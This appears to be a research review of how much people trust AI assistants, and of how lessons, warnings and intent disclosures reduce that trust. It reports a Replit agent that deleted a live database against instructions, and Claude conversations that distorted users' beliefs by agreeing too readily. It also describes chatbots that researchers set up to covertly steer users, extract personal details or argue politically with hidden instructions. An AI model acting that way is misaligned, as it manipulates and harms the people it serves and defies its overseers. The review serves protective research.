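These figures are rough. The 2-point gain in the last row was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the true threshold there could be higher. The formula also depends on people treating a more reliable assistant the same way, and it counts every mistake equally, although one missed cancer outweighs many correct verdicts on harmless moles. Even so, it explains how people can follow most of an assistant's errors and still be better off using it. The danger is in tasks where the assistant is often wrong or a single error does great harm.

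### Disclosing private information

An assistant can also draw private details out of people, and conversation makes this easier than a form does. When one person confides something, the other tends to confide something similarly personal in return, a norm psychologists call reciprocity. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that people do this with computers too. Some participants read a small disclosure about the computer, for example that it rarely got to run at full speed, before a question about their own disappointments. They gave more intimate answers than participants who got only the questions. People seem to reciprocate even though a program gives up nothing by "confiding".

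*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of modern chatbots with 502 people. Chatbots instructed to extract personal details obtained significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. The social approach, which used empathy and relatable stories, was among the most effective and made the conversation seem less risky. As in the experiments on wrong answers, the researchers created the threat themselves, so the trial provides little evidence of how often commercial chatbots try to extract personal details.

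Over-trust is only one possible reason people share personal information with chatbots. Some may answer a friendly question out of politeness, whatever they think of the company behind the chatbot. Others have to share details to get a useful answer, such as describing a rash when they ask about it. That may be why some people in the Pew survey used health chatbots without feeling comfortable sharing their details.

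Experience also does little to correct misplaced trust here, because users may never learn who has read a conversation or what a company has inferred from it. What they disclose can also move from one service to another. For a field experiment on persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) asked people who already used an assistant to have it write a handover document, so that the new chatbot could take over their preferences and personal instructions. This was convenient for the participants, but it also shows how easily a new operator can acquire what users have told an old one.

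### Being steered by an assistant with other aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily an assistant with a conflicting purpose can steer people. In the study, 233 people talked through imaginary decisions with an AI agent. Some decisions were about money, such as which product to buy, and others were about emotional matters, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The researchers randomly assigned people to a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden aim of pushing a harmful option, or an agent with a similar hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

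In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden-aim agent, 59.6% with the agent that also had tactics and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the hidden-aim agent and 35.8% for the neutral one, without explaining the difference.) In the emotional decisions, the corresponding rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to people's choices, so a business might be able to steer its customers with a one-line instruction and no expertise in psychology.

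Most people found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of those with the hidden-aim agent and 28.9% of those with the tactical agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

An assistant has more influence when it gives reasons, even false ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI then gave an honest or deceptive verdict, with or without an explanation, and people could revise their ratings. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than deceptive verdicts alone. They also changed beliefs more than honest explanations did, perhaps partly because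 people who had already judged a headline correctly had little to revise after an honest explanation. Explanations whose logic did not support their conclusion were less convincing. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a similar experiment with over 200 people, who trusted persuasive explanations of wrong answers almost as much as explanations of right ones.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

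In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and made sure that the conversation took place. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three US states. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it, and over that time their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then assigned 3,160 of them at random to one of three groups:

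- an ordinary assistant for eight weeks
- an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally
- an ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the person's view

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, just enough to pass the study's one-sided test of significance. This is equivalent to a shift of about 1 percentage point in votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, and the margin of error (−1.6 to 3.7) includes zero. One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

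Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it. This rarity only partly explains the campaign's small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Passing remarks in conversations about something else gave them little exposure to the argument. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

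The covert version also had a drawback for anyone who might try it. People in that group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as the others did. Cruder attempts are even easier to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode showed how abruptly a chatbot used by millions can start promoting a political claim, but these claims were so out of place that users' trust did little to hide them.

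This is reassuring about political persuasion on subjects that people rarely raise, but less so about shopping or personal advice, where users give the assistant an opening by asking what to buy or do. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the hidden aims concerned what people had come to discuss. Velez and colleagues also changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. A company that accepted a higher risk of discovery could also have its model argue more often and at greater length.

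People can evidently be moved by an argument while knowing its purpose. The open conversation changed many people's minds, although they rated that chatbot far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn (a gap of 1.55 standard deviations), and far more biased. The arguments may also be unsound. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that in separate experiments on openly political conversations, the AI's most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

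It is therefore uncertain how much over-trust helps assistants steer people. The covert assistant had a larger estimated effect on people who already trusted it (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Sabour and colleagues found a link between trust in AI and harmful financial choices, but it was not statistically significant (p = .09). Fan and colleagues found that people with high trust in AI were among the most vulnerable, but they measured trust in the explained answers rather than decisions, and trust in an answer is closer to a person's general attitude toward AI than a decision is. These experiments establish that assistants can steer people, but they give much weaker evidence that people who trust AI less are harder to steer.

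### Handing over decisions and permissions

A user may also stop asking for advice and let the assistant decide. Constantin describes Moot, an app in which five AI personas debate a user's life choices and vote on them. In the essay *Cognitive Surrender*, the engineer Osmani (2026) distinguishes software engineers who delegate work but still answer for the result from those who surrender and no longer feel there is anything left to check.

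Handing a decision to an AI is often sensible, and Shaw and Nave point out that it can be the best choice when the system has a better record, for instance at estimating a risk from a large amount of data. It causes harm when the user's own judgement was the safeguard. In the Columbia DBMI account, doctors resisted the AI's errors well if they formed their own view first, but deferred noticeably more if they saw its suggestion before thinking about the case. Seeing the suggestion first was enough to shift part of the diagnosis to the AI, even though no doctor had decided to hand it over.

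People who rely on AI for months may also lose the skill they would need to make decisions without it. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy (examining the gut with a camera) reporting that doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at making diagnoses on their own. Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary, describes a study by Xin and colleagues in which greater engagement with AI was correlated with higher AI literacy later, which was in turn correlated with better critical thinking scores. These are only correlations, and keen students may both engage more with AI and work harder at other things.

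An agent is an assistant that can carry out actions, such as sending messages or changing files. Users can decide not to follow an assistant's bad advice, but an agent with permission to act may do damage before anyone checks its work. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to make no more changes. Over-trust only partly explains this. Lemkin had already complained in public that the agent was inventing data, but he kept using it because it let him build quickly. The product also gave the agent access to live data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, a protection that doesn't depend on how much customers trust the agent.

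### Trust and other causes in real cases

Cases of wrong answers show the same mixture of causes. In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 legal cases, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, had found them with AI tools and other online sources and told the court he had been fully confident they were genuine, which is a clear example of over-trust. His solicitor made a different mistake by relying on his client's research without checking it, which the judges called extraordinary. A lack of alternatives doesn't explain this failure, because a search of an ordinary legal database would have exposed the fake cases. A lesson about chatbots might not have helped the solicitor, because he placed too much trust in his client rather than in an AI tool.

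A medical case from the same year is harder to interpret. In *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning because for three months he had replaced the salt in his food with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT about substitutes for chloride. The doctors never saw the conversation. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning, though it said that context mattered.

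The man may have trusted the chatbot too much, but he also trusted his own judgment. He had studied nutrition at college and had decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment before he asked what could replace it. If the chatbot meant that bromide could replace chloride in cleaning products, as the doctors thought likely, its answer was incomplete rather than false, and he was the one who applied it to food. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes might not have stopped him, but he might have stopped if the chatbot had asked what he wanted the substitute for.

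Trust is a more likely cause of harm in the Florida pastor's lawsuit over ChatGPT's reassurances, because he says he set aside better advice from people around him. But the allegation is unproven, and a patient who fears hospital or its bills may prefer a reassuring answer regardless of how reliable he thinks a chatbot is.

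## Courses that teach how assistants persuade

People who know how a sales technique works may find it easier to resist. Some researchers have applied this principle in short lessons that explain how an assistant's human-sounding voice, compliments or well-timed questions can influence a user. Two older theories explain why such lessons might work, but they differ on what a learner needs to know.

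### Recognising a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how people use what they know about persuaders. Persuasion knowledge is awareness that a message has a persuasive purpose, and of the tactics it uses. People build it up over years of dealing with advertisers and salespeople. For example:

1. A shop assistant tells a customer that a coat suits her.
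2. The customer takes this as ordinary friendliness, so she has no reason to be on her guard.
3. She later learns that the shop trains its staff to flatter people. The same compliment now looks like a tactic, a shift the model calls a "change of meaning".
4. The next time she hears it, she can discount the compliment and judge the coat on its fit and price.

A shopper who understands a sales tactic may still buy the coat. Persuasion knowledge is supposed to help people pursue their own goals, which sometimes means accepting what a persuader offers.

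Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested the idea with a tactic that few people notice. Asking people whether they intend to do something makes them more likely to do it if they think well of it, and less likely if they don't. The researchers asked marketing students how likely they were to floss their teeth, or to eat fatty foods, in the next week. Some questions named a sponsor. A week later, 205 students reported what they had done.

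| Question the students saw | Times they flossed | Times they ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|
| None on this subject | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| Question with no sponsor | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Question from a medical or dental association | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Question from a trade group | 1.75 | 3.74 |

The question with no sponsor improved both habits. In a pretest, other students had rated the attempt to persuade at 2.43 on a seven-point scale for this question, and at 5.89 when the sponsor was a trade group with something to sell. The trade group's question had no detectable effect on how much fatty food students ate, and students who saw its question about flossing flossed far less than those who saw no question about flossing.

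Students who spotted the motive therefore resisted persuasion, but their judgement didn't improve. A manufacturer's wish to sell floss doesn't make flossing any worse for your teeth. A lesson about assistants could also make people more resistant without improving their judgement if it taught them to reject any advice that somebody profits from.

In another experiment, Williams and colleagues taught people that such questions are a persuasion tactic, and the questions then had less effect on their behaviour. This is good evidence that a lesson can weaken a tactic. However, they found that people corrected for the tactic only when they had attention to spare, which someone talking to a voice assistant while cooking or driving may not have.

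### Preparing a defence in advance

Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire introduced with Demetrios Papageorgis in 1961, takes its name from vaccination. A weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one, and McGuire argued that a weak argument can similarly prepare a person for a strong one. He was interested in beliefs that people rarely hear anyone question, such as the value of brushing your teeth, because people have little practice defending them.

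The first part of an inoculation is a threat, such as an explicit warning or an unexpected objection, which makes people realise that someone could attack their belief. In the second part, they read a few weak arguments against the belief, each with a reply. This should motivate them to think of more arguments for their belief, so that they are better prepared for a strong attack later.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the original experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands. It used two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education matters. Some students read essays that raised objections to these beliefs and answered them, others read only supporting arguments, and the rest read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on both beliefs.

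On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 points among those who had read nothing beforehand, and 2.40 points among those who had read only supporting arguments, so reassurance gave no protection. After the attack, inoculated students averaged only 0.60 points higher than unprepared students (11.51 versus 10.91), partly because the inoculation essays had themselves lowered belief slightly. Inoculation clearly helped on the topic of education, but on antibiotics it was not detectably better than no preparation.

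Inoculation in this original form strengthens a particular belief, whereas persuasion knowledge is about the persuader. Practice in answering objections to antibiotics doesn't prepare a student for an argument about pensions. A student who knows that flattery is a sales tactic can look out for it on any subject, but won't necessarily have an answer to a false claim about antibiotics. A chatbot can argue about almost anything, so a course can't rehearse every argument in advance, and courses on assistants mostly teach tactics.

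Some researchers also use the term "inoculation", or "prebunking", for lessons on manipulation tactics. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players learn these tactics by playing someone who produces misinformation. (A later section discusses the side effects of such games.) Fransen and colleagues argue that this process differs from McGuire's inoculation, and that a message may still influence the beliefs of people who know it is misleading.

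*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but they got better at telling true information from false only if they were also prompted to think about accuracy. The paper adds that most research on prebunking used fixed messages such as social media posts, while a chatbot can mix helpful and manipulative replies in one conversation.

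Recognising an attempt to persuade also offers limited protection when the arguments are convincing, as the open conversations about basic income in the experiment by Velez and colleagues showed. A lesson about tactics is more likely to help when an assistant uses one the user hasn't noticed, such as a compliment that keeps them talking.

### Two lessons about voice assistants

*The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of such lessons about assistants. The researchers wanted to teach users of voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa to recognise, understand and deal with attempts to persuade them, an ability called persuasion literacy. They expected people who understood these tactics to see the assistant as less human, trust it less and tell it less about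 themselves.

Researchers built two online modules and tested each on a separate group of students in April 2024. Each session took about 25 minutes. Students read illustrated texts and did exercises, and could retry an exercise up to three times if they got it wrong. Everyone saw a model answer after each exercise, so they all finished with the same information.

One module, "The Humanity of Technology", explained why people treat machines as if they were human. It opened with a 1944 film by the psychologists Heider and Simmel in which most viewers see simple moving shapes as characters with intentions. Learners then read about research showing that people apply social habits to computers, such as sharing personal information after a computer presents information about itself, or applying gender stereotypes to its voice. The last part applied this research to voice assistants and covered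 risks such as misplaced trust and careless disclosure. In one exercise, learners had to say how a male or female voice might affect people's confidence in a satnav's directions.

The other module, "Understanding and Avoiding Persuasion", taught specific tactics and how to resist them. It covered design features that make technology seem human, such as expressing emotion or adapting to the user, and traits that may make people more susceptible, such as loneliness. In case studies, learners identified a tactic, worked out its purpose and chose a defence. In one exercise, a voice assistant recommends a cough medicine and then asks more questions about the user's health. Learners had to suggest why, and the correct answers were that the details could help it target advertising and recommend other products later.

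Students filled in a set of questionnaires, completed one module and immediately filled in the same questionnaires again. The table shows the average scores before and after the module, on five-point scales.

| Measure | Humanity module (36 people) | Tactics module (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how assistants persuade | 3.47 → 3.93 | 3.37 → 4.08 |
| Belief that assistants aim to persuade and sell | 2.75 → 3.21 | 2.98 → 3.73 |
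| "I can prevent voice assistants from influencing my decisions" | 3.42 → 3.00 | 3.62 → 3.35 (n.s.) |
| "I notice when my decisions are influenced" | 3.31 → 3.08 (n.s.) | 3.00 → 3.44 |
| Trust with personal information | 2.29 → 1.96 | 2.35 → 1.92 |
| Willingness to disclose personal information | 2.38 → 2.19 (marginal) | 2.43 → 2.40 (n.s.) |
| Sense of control over personal information | 2.23 → 2.23 (n.s.) | 2.04 → 2.42 |

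Trust fell after both modules. The effect sizes (*d*) were 0.49 for the humanity module and 0.59 for the tactics module, where *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes:

*d* = 0.33 / 0.67 ≈ 0.49

These effects are medium-sized by the usual conventions, but the groups were too small to estimate them precisely. Based on the published figures, the average fall in trust could plausibly be between 0.1 and 0.6 points for the humanity module and between 0.2 and 0.7 points for the tactics module.

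The evidence on disclosure is weaker. After the humanity module, willingness to disclose fell by 0.19 points, which met only the study's looser threshold for a marginal effect (p < .10). The reported p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. A two-sided test of the same change gives a p-value of about .06, before correcting for the roughly twenty scores the researchers compared. After the tactics module, willingness to disclose hardly changed, although trust had fallen by more. Students could evidently lose trust in how an assistant handles personal information and still be about as willing to share it.

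### What students learned about their own defences

After the humanity module, students were less sure that they could stop an assistant from influencing them. Markus and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that students realised how hard it is to prevent unconscious influence. If the students had been overconfident before, their new answers may have been more accurate. But the students may also have decided that resistance was pointless, and the study did not test whether they could resist.

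The tactics module taught specific defences and made students more confident that they would notice persuasion. It did not make them more confident that they could avoid it. The researchers suspect that this takes practice in realistic situations, which neither module provided.

Several of the measures that improved are hard to interpret because the questions have no clear right answer. Students scored higher on persuasion knowledge if they agreed more strongly with statements such as "The aim of voice assistants is to sell products". That may be true of a shopping recommendation but not of a weather forecast. A student who came to see a sales pitch in every reply would score high without being any better at spotting a real one. A better test would mix persuasive and neutral replies and count how often students told them apart.

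The increased sense of control after the tactics module is also ambiguous, because some of it may have been misplaced. One statement was "I believe I have control over how personal information is used by voice assistants". A student who has learned some defences can be more careful about what she says, but the lesson doesn't change what a company does with the recordings it already has.

### Did the lessons reduce over-trust?

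Markus and colleagues conclude that lower trust may help with risks such as over-trust. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their results don't establish it.

The study did not measure how much trust the assistants deserved. Students' trust was below the midpoint of 3 before the lessons, so the lessons may have made some of them more distrustful than the facts justified. But students could still have been too trusting at the start, since a company with very poor data practices might deserve an even lower score.

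The trust scale also covered only privacy, with questions such as whether voice assistants "would handle personal information in a competent fashion". A student could answer no and still believe everything the assistant said about medicine. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether such a lesson would make people more careful with wrong answers.

The study had no control group, which is a more basic problem. Students had just spent 25 minutes reading about the risks of voice assistants and could probably guess which answers the researchers hoped for. Answering the same privacy questions twice may also have made them think harder about their data the second time.

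Another experiment shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, gave some people an interactive tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training, while a control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale after the tutorial, which would look like a success on its own. But it also fell from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video:

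fall after the tutorial − fall after the video = 0.43 − 0.37 = 0.06 points

This difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that trust fell in both groups because the video and the tutorial both discussed AI's limitations. If so, much of the fall that Markus and colleagues observed may have come from spending time on the problems of voice assistants rather than from learning about persuasion in particular, and a short news report about data leaks might have lowered trust just as much.

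Markus and colleagues argue that their modules did more than make students generally warier, because each module changed different scores. Willingness to disclose, for example, fell significantly only after the humanity module. But when groups are small, an effect can be significant in one and not in another even if its true size is the same in both. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference in disclosure at 0.16 points, with a standard error of about 0.15, so it could easily be chance. Students' confidence that they would notice persuasion supports the argument better, because it fell slightly after one module and rose after the other. Trust fell after both modules, so it doesn't support the argument.

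The participants were also an unusual group. They were students at a German university, about 21 years old on average, who took part for course credit. Women were 33 of the 36 people who took the humanity module and 27 of the 34 who took the tactics module. In both groups, nearly half used voice assistants less than once a month or never. People may find it easy to accept advice about a device they rarely use, since they don't have to change any habits. Those who rely on an assistant every day may have more reason to resist the lesson, or more experience to connect it with.

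The researchers did not measure behaviour or how long the changes lasted. They acknowledge this and propose a test in which a chatbot confides in people to encourage them to confide in return, and researchers count what trained and untrained users reveal. Until someone runs that test, the study is best read as evidence that students can learn in under half an hour about how assistants persuade, and that they report lower trust immediately afterwards.

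### What advertising lessons add

Advertising researchers have taught people about persuasion for much longer, often in lessons for children. They too have mostly measured attitudes, such as how much children like an advert, according to *Promoting Resilience to Food Commercials Decreases Susceptibility to Unhealthy Food Decision-Making*. That study aimed to find out whether the lessons affected decisions about food.

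In their earlier pilot study, *Food Advertising Literacy Training Reduces the Importance of Taste*, children watched videos of 12 restaurant commercials with commentary. After the training, taste counted for less in their decisions about what to eat. This result is more informative than a questionnaire about adverts, because it concerns the choices that adverts are supposed to influence.

But only five of the commentary's 12 messages gave facts about advertising, such as that commercials exist to sell things. The other seven encouraged children to dislike the adverts, with lines such as "these foods don't make you happy". The children may have changed their choices because they understood advertising better, or because the video itself persuaded them. The same doubt applies to any lesson about assistants that both explains tactics and lists dangers. To separate the two effects, researchers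 would need to compare a lesson that only explains with one that only warns.

*Strengthening Children’s Advertising Defenses* explains that even children who understand advertising may not think to apply their knowledge while watching modern adverts, which often appeal to emotion. The paper therefore recommends telling children what an advert is for just before they see it. Adults are better at applying what they know, but Williams and colleagues found that they too need spare attention to do so. Users have few reasons to recall an earlier lesson during a friendly conversation with an assistant. To help them apply what they know, researchers have tried brief warnings just before a chat, as in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

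Research on inoculation gives a rough idea of how long a lesson's protection might last. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains as finding that inoculation's effects weaken after about 13 days without a reminder. That figure may not apply to lessons about assistants, but it is a reason to test people weeks after a lesson, since a test the same afternoon can't show whether they need regular refreshers.

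### Learning from being fooled

Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, argues that facts alone won't be enough, however often people hear them. In his proposal, learners also need guided experience of an AI getting something wrong. He expects them to go through three stages:

1. They are impressed by what the assistant can do and accept most of its answers.
2. It lets them down in a way that matters to them, and they feel frustrated or embarrassed.
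3. They learn to decide, task by task, whether to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert.

The teacher's job is to make the second stage safe. Learners start with creative tasks, where a mistake does little harm, and move on to factual and personal questions. They also practise sorting tasks by risk, giving a birthday poem a green light, for example, and a clause in a legal contract a red one.

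Users may enjoy the conversations that mislead them, which is one reason not to rely on everyday experience to teach people how assistants persuade. People are unlikely to learn from bad advice that seemed good to them. Komissarov cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for cases where the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, often by agreeing too readily. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion.

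His own evidence comes from a programming course with 57 students in autumn 2025. One student let an AI design an entire application, which then failed during a live demonstration. The student called this "humiliating", and afterwards took over designing the structure and wrote tests for the AI's code. Another student asked an AI about a statistical method and got only praise, although a classmate immediately saw a basic error in the method. That student began asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was any good.

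These stories are plausible, and the second student's habit is easy to copy. But Komissarov says the proposal is untested. The course had no control group and no validated measure of trust before and after, and he was hoping for a particular result. Both students might have learned just as much from a good explanation or a few more months of practice.

The theoretical argument also has a gap. Komissarov compares telling students that AI makes things up to the essays of supporting arguments in McGuire's experiments, which gave little protection. But those essays supported what people already believed, whereas telling students about AI errors is closer to the explicit warning that can form the first part of an inoculation. McGuire's results also didn't depend on people going through a bad experience. According to Fransen and colleagues, his original experiment got similar results whether people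 wrote out their defence or only read one, and reading was enough in the replication too. Studies of AI users would be needed to show that first-hand failure teaches people more than facts do.

Komissarov suggests a trial that would randomly assign people to guided experience, factual teaching or no lesson, and later examine their actual decisions. It should include many cases in which the AI is right, because a student who has just suffered an embarrassing failure may reject the AI's next ten answers.

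## Warnings and alerts about a chatbot's aims

A warning just before a chat, or an alert during it, takes seconds to read and doesn't rely on users remembering an earlier lesson. Three studies published between August and October 2026 tested such notices with chatbots that were trying to change people's minds. The notices ranged from a general caution about AI to a commentary on the tactics in each reply.

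### What warnings did before chatbots

Since at least the early 1960s, psychologists have studied forewarning, which means telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them. Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled the results of these experiments in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*. In several, researchers told students that they were about to hear an argument for an unwelcome university policy, such as a new final exam. The students then heard the argument and gave their opinion.

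Across 17 studies, warned people were persuaded 0.38 standard deviations less than people who got the same message without a warning. In seven studies that also had a group who heard no message, warned people still ended up about 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group, though this estimate is less certain.

The type of warning made little difference. Resistance was about as strong when the warning mentioned only an intent to persuade (0.45) as when it gave only the topic and the speaker's position (0.42). This counts against reactance, a popular explanation in which people resist because they resent a threat to their freedom to think as they like. If reactance were the main reason, warnings that stated the intent to persuade should have produced the most resistance.

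A better explanation is that warned people use the time before the message to think of objections. Warnings had a large effect when the topic had immediate consequences for the listener (0.92) and practically none when it didn't (0.01). They had no detectable effect in three studies that gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the message. Consistent with this, Williams and colleagues found that people need spare attention to resist a tactic.

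Wood and Quinn also found no sign that the effect of a warning depended on how strong the arguments were. Warned people may have resisted strong arguments about as much as weak ones.

Warnings can backfire temporarily. When researchers asked for opinions after the warning but before the message, people had on average moved *towards* the position they were about to hear (by 0.37 standard deviations), and they moved further if they expected the message to come from an expert. Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to lose an argument feel less gullible if they agree in advance. The shift disappeared when the researchers said that the message had been cancelled, but it is still a reason not to describe a chatbot as almost impossible to resist.

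### A general warning about language models

The least specific notice comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, in which Orchinik and Rand report two experiments with Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

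The chatbot argued against each person's starting opinion, but for people near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose its side at random. Everyone had at least three exchanges with it and then gave their opinion again.

Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced, and that they sometimes make honest mistakes. Participants also read that someone can "prompt" a model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may then emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same paragraph and was also told which side the chatbot would argue.

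Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The absolute effect was modest, about two points on a 100-point scale. That is only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned people moved on average. It differs from the 48.1% figure because the chatbots were much more persuasive on some topics than on others, and the averages weight the topics differently. The percentage is better for judging how much of a chatbot's influence a warning removes, and the point difference for judging how far it changes people's final opinions.

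Warning people which side the chatbot would take reduced attitude change barely more than a general warning did. The reduction was 3.5 points with the specific warning and 3.2 with the general one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .86). Naming the side may have helped so little because a chatbot's position is usually obvious from its first reply. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the extra detail.

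Orchinik and Rand also asked people how much they trusted generative AI overall, before and after the conversation. The warning lowered this trust by 0.83 points out of 100, a change that was not statistically significant (the interval ran from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). They conclude that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion, without making them more suspicious of AI in general.

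This result is encouraging, especially as the warning mentioned honest mistakes as well as manipulation. It is good evidence that general trust did not fall much, but weaker evidence that it did not fall at all, because the interval includes falls in trust as large as the warning's two-point effect on opinions.

Some of the apparent resistance may also come from people's reluctance to admit that a chatbot had persuaded them just after they read a warning about it. The first experiment partly addressed this by including a choice between two charities in its measure of attitudes, but the other four items measured opinions. The same doubt applies to the next two experiments.

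### Saying that it is an AI, and saying what it is for

An identity label states only that users are dealing with an AI, which the European Union's AI Act now requires chatbot providers to make clear. An intent disclosure also includes what the AI has been set up to persuade them of, and how. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults.

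Each participant chatted with an OpenAI model that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which people had been fairly easy to persuade in an earlier study. They presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign, and instructed the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They did not tell the chatbot which notice a person had seen, so it could not adjust its approach to the notice.

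| Group | What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | A card before the chat, and a banner during it, saying that the chat partner was an AI | 13.1 points |
| Intent disclosure | The same card with the chatbot's aim, method and instructions added, and a banner repeating the aim | 6.3 points |

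People had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds. The longer version read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the policy. It also quoted part of the chatbot's real instructions and explained that they told it not to reveal its goal.

The identity label made no practical difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and their data ruled out anything larger. This is stronger evidence than a non-significant result, which a small experiment can produce even when there is a real effect. The label also had at most a negligible effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulative they found it.

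The most likely reason is that people already knew the information on the label. When asked afterwards who they had been talking to, 98% to 99% of people in every group said an AI chatbot, including those who had been shown no label. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it, so poor visibility doesn't explain the result. Nearly 30% of the control group also remembered a label, although they hadn't been shown one.

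Labels could be more useful in a social media feed, where people often can't tell what is AI-generated, but even there, knowing the source may not make a message less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They also cite a study by Boissin and colleagues in which a conversation was about as persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

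The intent disclosure halved the chatbot's influence. Its estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies, but the method pulls the separate estimates towards their average, so this is weaker evidence than 60 independent results would be. About a fifth of the people who saw the disclosure did not recall it correctly afterwards. The researchers estimated a reduction of about 8.6 points among those who took it in, compared with 6.7 points for the whole group in the same analysis.

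People who saw the disclosure said they had looked harder for flaws and thought of more counterarguments. Their messages partly support this, since 15.5% of these people openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the label. The disclosure group also wrote slightly more messages than the control group. These results fit the older research's explanation that people who are warned resist by thinking of objections.

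### A price for the chatbot and the campaign

The intent disclosure also made people think less of the chatbot and of whoever was behind it. Compared with people who saw only the identity label, those who saw the intent disclosure rated the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale and 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale, but they were not detectably angrier.

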